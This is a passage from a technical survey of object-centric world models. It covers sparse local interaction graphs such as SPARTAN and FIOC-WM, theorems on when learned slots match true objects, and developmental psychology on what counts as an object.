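$$\bar A = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A^2+I} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A^1+I} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

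The 1 at the bottom left is a path from the arm to the blue block, although neither layer connects them directly. If the two layers swapped their connections, the blue block would receive the red block's information before the arm's had reached it:

$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

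Now the bottom-left entry is 0. Entries can also exceed 1. If the blue block received information from the red one in both layers of the first example, there would be two paths from red to blue, and the entry would be 2.

An open path shows only that information can get through, and the network might not use it. SPARTAN's training objective therefore encourages the model to close unused paths.

### Removing links without losing accuracy

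The obvious objective would add a fixed penalty for each path to the prediction error. Lei and colleagues found that this was sensitive to the size of the penalty, and that a large one removed every connection. They instead minimise the expected number of paths while requiring the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ to stay at or below a target $\tau$, which they set to the error of a fully connected model:

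$$\max_{\lambda > 0} \, \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar A|\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] - \tau\big).$$

Here $|\bar A|$ is the sum of the entries and $\theta$ are the network's weights. Training raises $\lambda$ when the error is above the target and lowers it when the error is below. Training starts with a high $\lambda$, so the model learns to predict before it starts to close paths.

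This objective handles rare contacts better than a penalty on a global graph would. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1,000 and a link between two balls reduces the error by 0.5 in a collision, which happens in one step out of 100. The average reduction is 0.005, which gives a benefit of 5 when multiplied by $\lambda$. A local link that is open only during collisions adds 0.01 to the average number of paths, and a permanent link adds 1, so training would keep either one. If collisions were ten times rarer, the benefit would fall to 0.5. Training would then remove a permanent link but keep a local one, which would add only 0.001.

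### How accurate the graphs are

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on two simulations, Interventional Pong and CREATE, and on recordings of real traffic. Interventional Pong has two paddles, a ball and a score, and some versions change the physics, for example by adding gravity on one side. CREATE is a two-dimensional world in which balls meet walls, ladders and cannons. The researchers measured errors in the graphs by structural Hamming distance, which is the number of links one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph.

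| Structural Hamming distance (lower is better) | Interventional Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Transformer with thresholded attention | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One global graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | not tested |

The transformer had an unfair advantage, because Lei and colleagues used the true graphs to choose its threshold. SPARTAN's sparse connections reduced its accuracy little, if at all. Its prediction error was slightly lower than the transformer's in both simulations and almost the same on traffic (0.52 against 0.51).

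The distances look less impressive next to that of an empty graph, which has no links between objects. In Pong, the paddles always follow the ball, so the true graph has at least two links at every step, and an empty graph would have a distance of at least 2. SPARTAN's 1.51 is modestly better, while both alternatives do worse than an empty graph. In CREATE, objects affect each other only occasionally, so an empty graph might do quite well, but Lei and colleagues don't include one in their comparison.

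A second test gives better evidence that the links matter to the predictions. Lei and colleagues removed objects that, according to the true graph, had no effect on the object being predicted, and measured how much the prediction error changed. The transformer's error changed by 1,140% in Pong, 138% in CREATE and 33% on traffic. The global graph's error changed by only 22% in Pong, where the true links hardly vary, but by 74% in CREATE. SPARTAN's error changed the least of any model's in CREATE. On traffic, it changed by less than the 22% that earlier researchers had achieved with a training method designed for this problem.

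A rule based on distance, like the 10 cm rule for the pucks, can fail in traffic because a car far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a nearby one going the other way. SPARTAN's links mostly agreed with people's judgements about which vehicles mattered, but those judgements are subjective, so the traffic column in the table is only a rough guide.

SPARTAN can also show what has changed in an environment. During training, each version of the physics has its own extra token, and a path from that token to an object means that the change affects the object. To adapt to a new version, SPARTAN adjusts only one token to fit five recordings, while the network stays fixed. On versions seen in training, it was often as accurate as if it had been given the version's identity. Lei and colleagues expect this adaptation to fail for behaviour unlike anything in training, such as a ball that teleports.

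All of SPARTAN's results in the two simulations depend on perfect information about where the objects are. Lei and colleagues took each object's outline from the simulator and encoded each object separately, so no slot could contain part of another object. A learned slot encoder doesn't guarantee this separation. If the red block's slot also contained the blue block's position, the model could predict a collision from the red slot alone, and the penalty would encourage removing the link from blue to red. The graph would still correctly show how information flows between the slots, but it would miss the blue block's effect on the red one. A sparse mask can also select the wrong slot, as happened with a world model called Do-JEPA.

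### Learning the links from pixels

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for true outlines. Their model, FIOC-WM, applies Slot Attention to the features of a pretrained vision network and then divides each object's state into a constant part $c$, for properties such as colour and mass, and a changing part $d$, for properties such as position and speed. The model assumes that objects change by themselves and through the objects they are interacting with:

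$$d_{t+1}^i = f_{\text{self}}(d_t^i, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d_t^i, d_t^j, c^j).$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ contains the objects that affect object $i$ at time $t$. (The full version also has noise terms.) An interaction can alter only the part of an object's state that changes over time, so a collision can move a red block but can't turn it blue.

Feng and colleagues tried several ways of finding $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$, including a dependence test like the one in Causal Dynamics Learning, a codebook, and a separate random draw for each link. In Sprites-World, a simulation of simple moving shapes, all of them produced more accurate graphs than thresholded attention, including for new combinations of objects. The separate draws worked best, especially with many objects, which fits the concern that a codebook becomes unwieldy as the number of possible contacts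 grows.

FIOC-WM also uses the graph to act. To move a kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first chooses an interaction between the arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy carries out each step. A person can read this plan, provided that the slots really represent the kettle and the stove.

On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, replacing the changing graph with one that always connected every object lowered the success rate from 81% to 63%. Better predictions may not explain the whole difference, because the high-level policy also chooses its goals from the graph. Success on Libero also doesn't establish that the graph's links were correct. FIOC-WM relies on a pretrained model to find the objects, and Feng and colleagues report that its interaction models mostly generalise to kinds of object that were in their training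 data.

### Using changing links to separate causes

Local links can also help a model separate quantities that it would otherwise mix. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies the hidden parameters of a physical system, such as masses and damping, which stay fixed within a recording but differ between recordings. An encoder estimates the parameters from a recorded path, and a version of SPARTAN uses these estimates to predict the path.

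Suppose one parameter affects only the first part of a system and another affects only the second. The true graph has two links. If the model learns half the sum and half the difference of the parameters, as in the earlier example of mixed block positions, both parts depend on both learned numbers, so the graph has four links. Penalising links therefore favours learning the unmixed parameters. This doesn't work if both parameters affect exactly the same parts, because the mixed and unmixed graphs then have the same number of links.

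Baumgartner and colleagues prove that the number of usable systems is larger when the links can change over time. For each parameter $i$, one looks at everything it affects, its children $\mathrm{Ch}(i)$, and lists the parameters that affect each child. The model can separate parameter $i$ from the rest if it is the only one on every list, across all the local graphs $\mathcal{G}_l$:

$$\bigcap_{l} \; \bigcap_{a \in \mathrm{Ch}_{\mathcal{G}_l}(i)} \mathrm{Pa}_{\mathcal{G}_l}(a) = \{i\}.$$

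Suppose three balls have unknown masses $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$. In a global graph, every mass can affect every ball, so all the lists are the same and the condition fails. When balls 1 and 2 collide, each has the local list $\{m_1, m_2\}$. When balls 1 and 3 collide, each has the list $\{m_1, m_3\}$. Neither collision is enough alone, but $m_1$ is the only mass on both lists. With just two balls, the lists would always be $\{m_1, m_2\}$, and the condition would fail even with local graphs.

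The proof also requires the model to reproduce the system's behaviour, use no more links than the true system, and have the right number of parameters. The effects of the parameters must vary enough to tell the parameters apart, and paths must be able to cross from one region of states to another.

The experimental results mostly matched the theory. Baumgartner and colleagues used four simulated systems and trained each model eight times on each system. In two of the systems a global graph is enough, and both SPARTAN and a model with a global graph recovered the parameters almost perfectly. In the other two, one with a spring that sometimes goes slack and one with five colliding balls, only SPARTAN did so consistently. An ordinary transformer also did well on the colliding balls, perhaps because its attention was already sparse enough. All the models reconstructed the paths about equally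 well, so prediction error could not be used to tell which models had separated the parameters.

Changing a recovered parameter also had the expected effect. In a system of two particles, only one of them on a spring, raising one learned parameter weakened the spring without changing the other particle's path. However, this result concerns masses, springs and damping, and the models received the particles' positions directly. The theorem doesn't show that sparse attention would separate an image into one slot per object.

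### How sparse the true links are

These methods all assume that most things don't affect most other things most of the time. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in eight standard robot-control environments, where a simulator provides the true equations of motion. The test used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much a tiny change in each current variable would alter each variable at the next time step. If one variable has no effect on another, the derivative is zero.

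Over a million steps per environment, very few entries were always zero:

| Environment | State variables | Entries always zero |
|---|---|---|
| ReacherHard | 4 | 3 of 16 (18.75%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 16 | 30 of 256 (11.72%) |
| CheetahRun and WalkerRun | 18 each | 17 of 324 (5.25%) in each |
| The other four | 4 to 8 | none |

Every action affected every state variable at some point. These counts may even overstate how sparse the global graphs are, because Pandaram and colleagues recorded trained agents, and an entry that was always zero in those recordings might be nonzero in situations the agents avoided.

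Many other entries were zero part of the time, and contact explained much of the pattern. In tasks where a robot finger turns an object, more entries were zero while the object spun freely than while the finger pushed it. In BallInCup, where a ball hangs from a cup on a string, more were zero when the string was slack. These patterns usually lasted several steps and then changed abruptly. These results favor local graphs over a sparse global one.

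These environments are a harsh test for claims about objects, though, because each variable is a single number and most describe the joints of one body. Moving a hip affects the knee because the two are attached, whereas blocks on a table can stay apart for minutes. A graph with one node per object could be much sparser than these Jacobians, but if the whole robot fit in a single slot, the graph wouldn't show how its parts affect each other.

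Pandaram and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary neural network learns which links are missing when it is trained to predict. The network's Jacobian had far fewer near-zero entries than the Jacobian of the true equations. Penalising large entries produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. Even when they trained the network to match the true Jacobian, the share of zeros remained orders of magnitude too low.

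## When is a slot guaranteed to match a true object?

A graph of links between slots describes a scene only if each slot holds one object. Training a slot encoder to reconstruct images doesn't ensure this by itself, but since 2023 several groups have proved that, under certain assumptions about the images and the model, perfect training without labels must produce slots that match the true objects.

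### Why the problem needs assumptions

A hidden variable is identifiable if perfect training on unlimited data would recover it, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the slots. In general, the variables behind an image are not identifiable. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give a short argument for this. Let $f$ be the renderer, the function that turns the true state $z$ of a scene into an image. Take any invertible function $\phi$ that mixes the variables, and use it to define a second state and a second renderer:

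$$\hat z = \phi^{-1}(z), \qquad \hat f(\hat z) = f(\phi(\hat z)).$$

Applying the second renderer to the second state gives $f(\phi(\phi^{-1}(z))) = f(z)$, which is the original image. The mixture of the red and blue blocks' positions from earlier is one example of a second state. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the two descriptions agree on every image. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem remains even if the true variables are statistically independent.

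A guarantee therefore has to rule out the harmful choices of $\phi$, either by restricting how the true variables are distributed or by restricting the renderer. Most proofs about objects restrict the renderer. Objects in real scenes are rarely independent (a coffee cup makes a table more likely), so a proof that required independence would not apply to many scenes.

### Pixels that belong to one object

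In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe is the first proof of this kind for slots. The proof assumes that a scene has $K$ objects, each described by $M$ variables such as position, size and colour. It also assumes that the renderer is smooth and invertible, so two different states never give the same image. Every combination of values must be possible, but some can be much more common than others.

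The proof needs two further conditions. To state the first, let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that change when object $k$ changes slightly:

$$I_k(z) = \Big\{ n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \neq 0 \Big\}.$$

The renderer is compositional if these sets never overlap, so that each pixel depends on at most one object. The red block can cover different pixels in different images, but no pixel in any image may depend on both blocks.

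The second condition, irreducibility, means that an object's pixels can't be split into two groups that carry independent information. The test uses a matrix with one row per pixel, which records how much that pixel changes with each of the object's variables. The rank of a group of pixels is the largest number of its rows that one can pick without any of them being a combination of the others. If a group's rank is lower than the sum of its two parts' ranks, the parts share information.

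Suppose an object has two variables and two pixels, with rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first pixel responds only to the first variable and the second only to the second. Each row has rank 1 and the pair has rank 2, so the ranks add up and the object splits into two independent parts. Suppose the object also has a third pixel with the row $(1,1)$, which responds to both variables. Any split of the three pixels then puts one row on one side, with rank 1, and two rows on the other, with rank 2. These ranks sum to 3, but the three rows together have rank 2, so every split is dependent and the object is irreducible.

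An object can pass this test for irreducibility only if it has more pixels than variables, which is rarely a problem in practice. A block passes easily because moving it changes the pixels along both its left and right edges. Passing the test doesn't establish that irreducibility captures what people mean by an object.

Without this condition, a model could reconstruct every image perfectly even though its slots didn't match the objects. If the red and blue blocks each had only the two independent pixels, a model could store the first variable of each block in slot 1 and the second variable of each in slot 2. Each pixel would still depend on only one slot, but each slot would hold half of each block.

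Under both conditions, Brady and colleagues prove slot identifiability. Each true object $k$ has exactly one learned slot $j$ such that

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$$

for some smooth, invertible function $h_k$. The slot contains everything about that object and nothing about any other. Theorem 1 states that this holds whenever the encoder is smooth and invertible and its inverse, the learned decoder, is also compositional. The slots must have the same size as the true objects' sets of variables.

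### Proof by contradiction

The proof compares ranks under the true and the learned renderer. Each true state corresponds to one learned state through a smooth, invertible function. By the chain rule, switching between true and learned states multiplies the matrix of pixel rows by an invertible matrix, which doesn't change its rank. Any group of pixels therefore has the same rank under both renderers.

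Suppose there are two blocks with two variables each, and each block's pixels have the rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in that block's variables. The learned model has two slots with two numbers each, and slot 1 draws pixels from both blocks.

Slot 1 can't draw all three red pixels and also a blue pixel. Under the true renderer, the red pixels have rank 2, and a blue pixel adds at least 1 because it depends on different variables. The group therefore has rank 3 or more, but a slot with two numbers can't produce a rank above 2.

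Slot 1 might instead draw only part of the red block, say the first two pixels, and leave the third to slot 2. Because the learned decoder is compositional, pixels from different slots depend on different numbers, so their ranks add. The red block would then have rank $2 + 1 = 3$ under the learned decoder, but its true rank is 2. Irreducibility guarantees the same contradiction for any other split of the block.

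Each slot therefore draws pixels from only one block. The slot's numbers also describe only that block, but this needs a separate argument. Suppose slot 2 draws the blue block. Its two numbers control a group of blue pixels with rank 2, so any change in them alters some blue pixel. Moving the red block alters no blue pixel, so it can't change slot 2.

Finally, Brady and colleagues show that the matching between slots and objects can't change from one scene to another. Because the matching is discrete, any change would require a jump somewhere along a smooth path of scenes, which a smooth encoder and renderer don't allow.

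Two of these steps depend on the size of the slots. If each slot held three numbers, slot 1 could draw a group of rank 3, so the first contradiction would disappear. Slot 2 could also store the red block's position in a spare number, and if the decoder ignored that number, the stored position would not affect the image.

### Testing the conditions

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues needed a way to measure how far a decoder is from being compositional. Their compositional contrast multiplies, for each pixel, the strengths of its responses to every pair of slots, then adds up the products:

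$$C_{\text{comp}}(f, z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \Big\| \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \Big\| \, \Big\| \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \Big\|.$$

A pixel that responds to one slot with strength 0.8 and to another with strength 0.1 adds their product, 0.08, to the measure. If the second response is zero, the pixel adds nothing. The measure is zero only if the decoder is compositional, so a model that brings both the measure and its reconstruction error to zero satisfies the theorem. Brady and colleagues rescaled the measure for existing slot models, because a decoder could otherwise score low just by responding weakly to every slot.

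They measured the result with a slot identifiability score. Other networks predict each object's variables from each slot, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation they explain. The score is the $R^2$ for a slot's own object minus the highest $R^2$ for any other object. If the red block's slot explains 95% of the variation in the red block and 20% in the blue one, it scores 0.75.

The first experiment used artificial data with two, three or five objects. Each object had three variables, which a small random network turned into 20 output values. Brady and colleagues trained 180 models on these values and varied how strongly the loss penalised the contrast. Among models with low reconstruction error, those with low contrast had high scores and those with high contrast did worse. The trend was similar when the objects' variables depended on each other. In that case, they didn't subtract the second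 $R^2$, because even a perfect slot helps to predict an object that is correlated with its own.

The second experiment tested Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes. None of these models includes the contrast in its loss, because computing it during training would take a lot of computation. The contrast still fell during training in all three, and the identifiability score generally rose as contrast and reconstruction error fell. The conditions therefore have some predictive value for ordinary slot models, even though some of the shapes overlapped, which the theorem doesn't allow.

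The slots in these models were also larger than the theorem permits, with 16 numbers for objects that have five variables. In all three models, even slots that described their own object well contained information about a second object. This leakage was only weakly related to the contrast and the reconstruction error. Like FG-ARI and mBO, both measures depend on the decoder's output, so they can't detect information that the decoder doesn't use.

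### Images that are sums of objects

Lachapelle and colleagues used a weaker condition on the decoder. An additive decoder draws one image per slot and adds the images together:

$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f^{(k)}(\hat z_k).$$

With an additive renderer, two slots can affect the same pixel, provided that neither changes how the pixel responds to the other. Additive renderers include every compositional renderer with continuous second derivatives, as well as some renderers that are not compositional.

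Additivity alone doesn't prevent mixing. If every pixel's brightness were a straight-line function of $r$ and $b$, the positions of the red and blue blocks, it would also be a straight-line function of their mixtures $u$ and $v$, so an additive decoder could use either pair. Curved responses can prevent this. If one pixel shows $r^2$, then in terms of the mixtures it shows

$$r^2 = \frac{(u+v)^2}{2} = \frac{u^2}{2} + uv + \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

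An additive decoder with one slot for $u$ and another for $v$ can't produce the product $uv$, so it can't draw this pixel. But the product could cancel if the pixels responded too similarly. For instance, a pixel that shows $r^2 + b^2$ also shows $u^2 + v^2$. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require the renderer to be sufficiently nonlinear, meaning its first and second derivatives must be linearly independent across the pixels. For two balls with two coordinates each, this requires at least 10 pixels.

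Under this condition, perfect reconstruction guarantees that, in the neighbourhood of each scene, the slots match the objects. Extending this guarantee to all scenes requires that the training scenes form one connected region and that each slot's drawing function be invertible. If the data contained two groups of arrangements with nothing in between, slot 1 could hold the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other.

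Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls. They compared additive and ordinary decoders by how well the learned state predicted the balls' true coordinates, on a scale of 0 to 100. When the balls moved in two dimensions, additive decoders scored 92.2 and ordinary ones 53.9. When the balls' positions also depended on each other, the scores were 99.9 and 78.1. Both kinds of decoder had very low reconstruction errors, so the difference barely showed in the training loss.

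The standard Slot Attention decoder is not additive, because the softmax over its masks makes each slot's share of a pixel depend on all the other slots.

### New combinations of familiar objects

A world model will encounter arrangements of objects that were missing from its training data. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, asked when slots still match the objects in such scenes. They assume that the training data contain every state of each object but only some combinations of those states.

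An additive decoder generalises easily to new combinations of objects. If it draws the red block and the blue block correctly from their own slots, it will also draw them correctly together. Lachapelle and colleagues proved a similar result and tested it by leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. The encoder is harder to control, because reconstruction trains it only on images in the data. It may divide a new combination into the wrong slots even if the decoder would have drawn the right ones correctly.

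Wiedemer and colleagues therefore had the model make its own practice images. They encode two training images, build a new set of slots $z'$ by choosing each slot at random from one image or the other, decode the result, and encode it again. The encoder should return the slots it started with:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z')) - z' \rVert^2\big],$$

where $\hat g$ is the encoder and $\hat f$ the decoder. Their theorem combines this loss with an additive decoder and the two conditions of Brady and colleagues. If both the reconstruction and consistency losses reach zero, the slots match the true objects in every combination.

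They tested the idea on Slot Attention with images of two shapes. During training, the properties of one shape closely followed those of the other. At test time, the shapes varied freely. All versions had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on familiar combinations, both for predicting the objects from the slots and for reconstructing the images. They differed on new combinations:

| Version of Slot Attention | Objects from slots ($R^2$) | Images ($R^2$) |
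|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also with the consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with fixed instead of random initial slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder helped little without the consistency loss. Slot Attention's random initialization also caused problems, because it makes the encoder's output vary from one pass to the next. The scores may make the slots look better than they are, since this test doesn't subtract information about the other object and the slots had 16 numbers each. Recombining slots is also harder in richer scenes, where choosing slots at random could produce an image with two backgrounds.

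New combinations can also occur within one object, such as a familiar shape and a familiar colour that never appeared together in training. C-SWM's slots became unreliable in such cases, but *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) found that object-centric models can handle new combinations of properties as well as of objects.

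### Shadows, reflections and occlusion

Suppose the red block casts a shadow on the table. A table pixel has brightness

$$x = c\,(1 - s(r)),$$

where $c$ is the brightness of the unshaded table and $s(r)$ is the fraction of light that the block at position $r$ removes. The pixel depends on both the table and the block, so the renderer isn't compositional. It isn't additive either. A shadow that removes half the light lowers the brightness by 0.4 on a table with brightness 0.8, but only by 0.2 on a table with brightness 0.4.

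If the table looks the same in every image, $c$ is a constant and only the block affects the pixel. The theorem of Brady and colleagues can then still apply, but the red block's slot has to draw both the block and its shadow.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allowed objects some influence on each other's appearance. Their principle is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. A car can move without altering the street, but nobody can move its front half and leave the back half behind. They measure complexity by derivatives. At order 0, two objects never affect the same pixel. At order 1, they can affect the same pixel, but changing one object doesn't change how the pixel responds to the other:

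$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i \, \partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for variables } i \text{ and } j \text{ of different objects.}$$

At order 2, this derivative can be nonzero, but every third derivative that involves both objects must be zero. In effect, the image can contain products of one object's variable and another's, in addition to a separate contribution from each object.

The theorem covers orders 0, 1 and 2. If different objects interact at most at order $n$, no object may split into two parts that interact only at order $n$ or below. Order 0 gives the 2023 conditions of compositionality and irreducibility, and the conditions of Lachapelle and colleagues satisfy those for order 1. Allowing more interaction between objects therefore requires more complex interactions within each object. The conditions must also hold for every choice of coordinates within a slot.

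Even order 2 does not cover the shadow in general. It allows the product $c \times r$, but as a shadow passes over a pixel, the brightness falls and then recovers, so $s$ is a curved function of $r$. Differentiating the pixel once with respect to $c$ and twice with respect to $r$ gives $-s''(r)$, which is not always zero. The same problem occurs at the edge of a block that partly hides another, where a pixel blends the two colours in proportions that depend on the front block's position. Away from the edge, each pixel depends on only one block. With translucent objects, the pixels that depend on both objects can cover a whole object.

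Complete occlusion causes a different problem by making the renderer non-invertible. If the blue block is entirely behind the red one, moving the blue block slightly leaves the image unchanged, so no encoder can recover its position from that image. Earlier video frames might contain the missing information, but these theorems treat each image separately.

Brady and colleagues approximated their 2024 conditions with two penalties on a transformer autoencoder. When the decoder draws pixel $l$, it attends to slot $k$ with weight $A_{lk}$, and the first penalty sums $A_{lj}A_{lk}$ over all pairs of slots. With two slots, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and weights of 1 and 0 give zero. The second penalty is the KL term of a variational autoencoder, which discourages the model from storing unnecessary information. This partly compensates for slots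 that have more dimensions than the true objects have variables, a number nobody knows in advance.

Brady and colleagues tested the penalties on flat sprites and on CLEVR6, where solids cast shadows and reflect each other. The table shows two scores as percentages. "Separation" is the adjusted Rand index, with each pixel assigned to the slot that affects it most. "Exclusivity" measures how much of the influence on a pixel comes from that slot.

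| Model | Sprites: separation | Sprites: exclusivity | CLEVR6: separation | CLEVR6: exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, slots decoded separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, attention penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, KL penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

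Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty, which fits the importance of slot size in the original proof. Slot Attention has the highest exclusivity on CLEVR6, but its decoder did not reconstruct the reflections. A reflection of one solid in another depends on both, so an accurate decoder would not get a perfect exclusivity score on these images. Both scores describe the decoder, so they don't rule out hidden leakage in the slots.

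### Identical objects and known changes

If two identical blue balls swap places, the image stays the same. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) point out in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* that this breaks the assumption of an invertible renderer, because two different lists of positions produce the same image. In their experiments, an earlier method that encodes the scene as an ordered list could not score above $1/k$ with $k$ indistinguishable balls, or 0.25 with four. It was almost perfect when each ball had its own colour.

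A related problem arises with any renderer that treats all slots alike, because swapping the contents of two slots leaves the image unchanged, even if the objects look different. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 theorem doesn't cover such renderers, although they expect it could.

Identical objects also force the encoder to make sudden jumps. If four identical balls sit at the corners of a square and the square turns slowly by 90 degrees, the final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must give the same output for both. But each ball has moved to the next corner, so the slots must have switched which ball they describe during the turn, which a smooth encoder with a fixed slot order can't do.

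Mansouri and colleagues treated the scene as an unordered set and used additional information from pairs of images. Between the two images $x$ and $x'$, one property of one object changes by a known amount $\delta$. An earlier method by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues trains an encoder $f$ so that the change in its output equals the known change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(x) + \delta - f(x') \rVert^2\big].$$

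With enough different changes, the method recovers every variable up to order, scale and offset. This is a stronger guarantee than the slot theorems give, since they allow position, size and colour to mix within a slot. For four balls with two coordinates each, the ordered-list encoder needs eight different changes. If one encoder processes every object, two are enough, because what it learns from a change to one ball applies to all of them. A slot may switch to another ball between the two images, so the method must first match the slots to find which object changed.

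This approach assumes that each object covers its own pixels, and it needs the known changes as supervision. A robot that nudges one block at a time could produce suitable pairs if it could measure each nudge, but a collision that moved a second block would violate the assumption of a single change.

### Assumptions about the slots' distribution

The other way to guarantee a match is to restrict how the variables are distributed. In 2024, Kori and colleagues did this with probabilistic slot attention, which assumes that the slots follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions and so avoids the requirement that objects never share pixels. But as Brady and colleagues note in *Interaction Asymmetry*, assumptions about the distribution can separate objects only in the kinds of scene that training covered. A guarantee for new combinations has to restrict the renderer too, because the result depends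 on it.

*LinSlot* (2026) uses a similar assumption to separate the attributes inside a slot. It models a slot as a sum of contributions from each attribute plus Gaussian noise. If each attribute follows a mixture of Gaussians and each contribution is a piecewise linear function, the attributes are identifiable up to order, scale and offset. A person would still have to work out which attribute is colour and which is size. The proof starts from the slot vector, not the image, so it can't establish that the slot holds only one object.

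*SlotFlow* (2025) applies slots to signals made of several frequencies, assuming that all components can be distinguished from one another. In 100 passes on the same signal, each slot always matched the same component, and its estimated frequency varied by less than 0.01 Hz. This shows that the matching is stable, but not that a slot contains no information about the other components.

### From images to dynamics

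A guarantee about images also helps a world model predict. If each slot is an invertible function of one object's variables, the links between slots are the same as the links between objects. For example, if the red block doesn't affect the blue block's next position, the red slot doesn't affect the blue slot's next value. Leakage breaks this correspondence. Proving that a learned local graph has the right links requires further assumptions about the dynamics.

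The guarantee also doesn't cover how simple the dynamics will look. A slot could store $2^r$ instead of the position $r$. As the block moves from 1 to 2 to 3 cm, the slot's value goes from 2 to 4 to 8, so the same action adds 2 and then 4. The slot identifies the block perfectly, but the transition model has to learn a more complicated rule, and a person who read the slot's value as a position would think the block was speeding up.

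The theorems also cover only what a single image shows. A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, and two blocks that look the same may have different masses, so a slot that captures everything visible about an object may still lack the information needed to predict its motion.

Evidence that slots help with dynamics has been harder to find than proofs about images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a consistent lack of empirical evidence that object-centric methods help to identify causal mechanisms. The theorems about new combinations don't provide this evidence. Suppose a model has seen the red and blue blocks in every position, but never touching. An additive decoder with well-matched slots could draw them in contact by adding two familiar pictures. But those pictures don't contain the information the transition model needs to predict that the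 red block will push the blue one.

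## What counts as one object, and how many slots should a model have?

The proofs about slots assume a given list of true objects. That list is easy to write for a red block and a blue block lying apart on a table. It is harder to write for a car, whose wheels travel with the body but also turn; for a stack of blocks, which a robot can push as a whole or take apart from the top; and for a robot arm, whose gripper moves with it but opens and closes separately. Brady and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that there is no universally agreed definition of an object. The criteria researchers use give different answers for the car, the stack and the arm.

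### Motion and appearance

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, argued that infants divide what they see into things that hold together as they move. In one set of experiments, four-month-olds watched a rod, its middle hidden behind a block, until their looking time had halved. They then saw either a whole rod or two separate pieces. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new. If the visible ends of the rod had moved together, they looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently perceived a single rod. If the rod had stood still, they looked equally long at both.

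Three-month-olds perceived two touching objects as one while both were still, even when they differed in colour, texture and shape. When one moved relative to the other, the infants perceived two. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989) describe an infant who grabbed a matchbox lying on a book as soon as it began to slide.

Under Spelke's principle of cohesion, two surfaces are on different objects if there is a gap between them, or if their motion changes which points are neighbours along the border. A parked car is therefore one object. When it drives off, points on the wheels keep getting new neighbours on the body, so the wheels count as separate objects. Cohesion can't separate things that touch and move together, such as a horse and rider (Spelke's example) or, similarly, a gripper and the block it holds.

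Greff and colleagues' work on the binding problem draws on perceptual grouping, which also uses appearance. Gestalt psychologists held that people group surfaces that share a colour or texture, have smoothly continuing edges or form a regular shape. Spelke found that adults used such cues on the displays where young infants did not. By this criterion, black tyres are separate from a red car even when it is parked, and two white blocks with aligned edges look like one object.

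### The rank test on a car

Brady and colleagues' condition of irreducibility, which says that an object's pixels can't be split into two groups carrying independent information, gives yet another answer. Let $p$ be the car's position along a road and $\theta$ the angle of a wheel. Body pixels change only with $p$, but wheel pixels change with both. With two pixels of each kind and one column per variable, the matrices might be

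$$J_{\text{body}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

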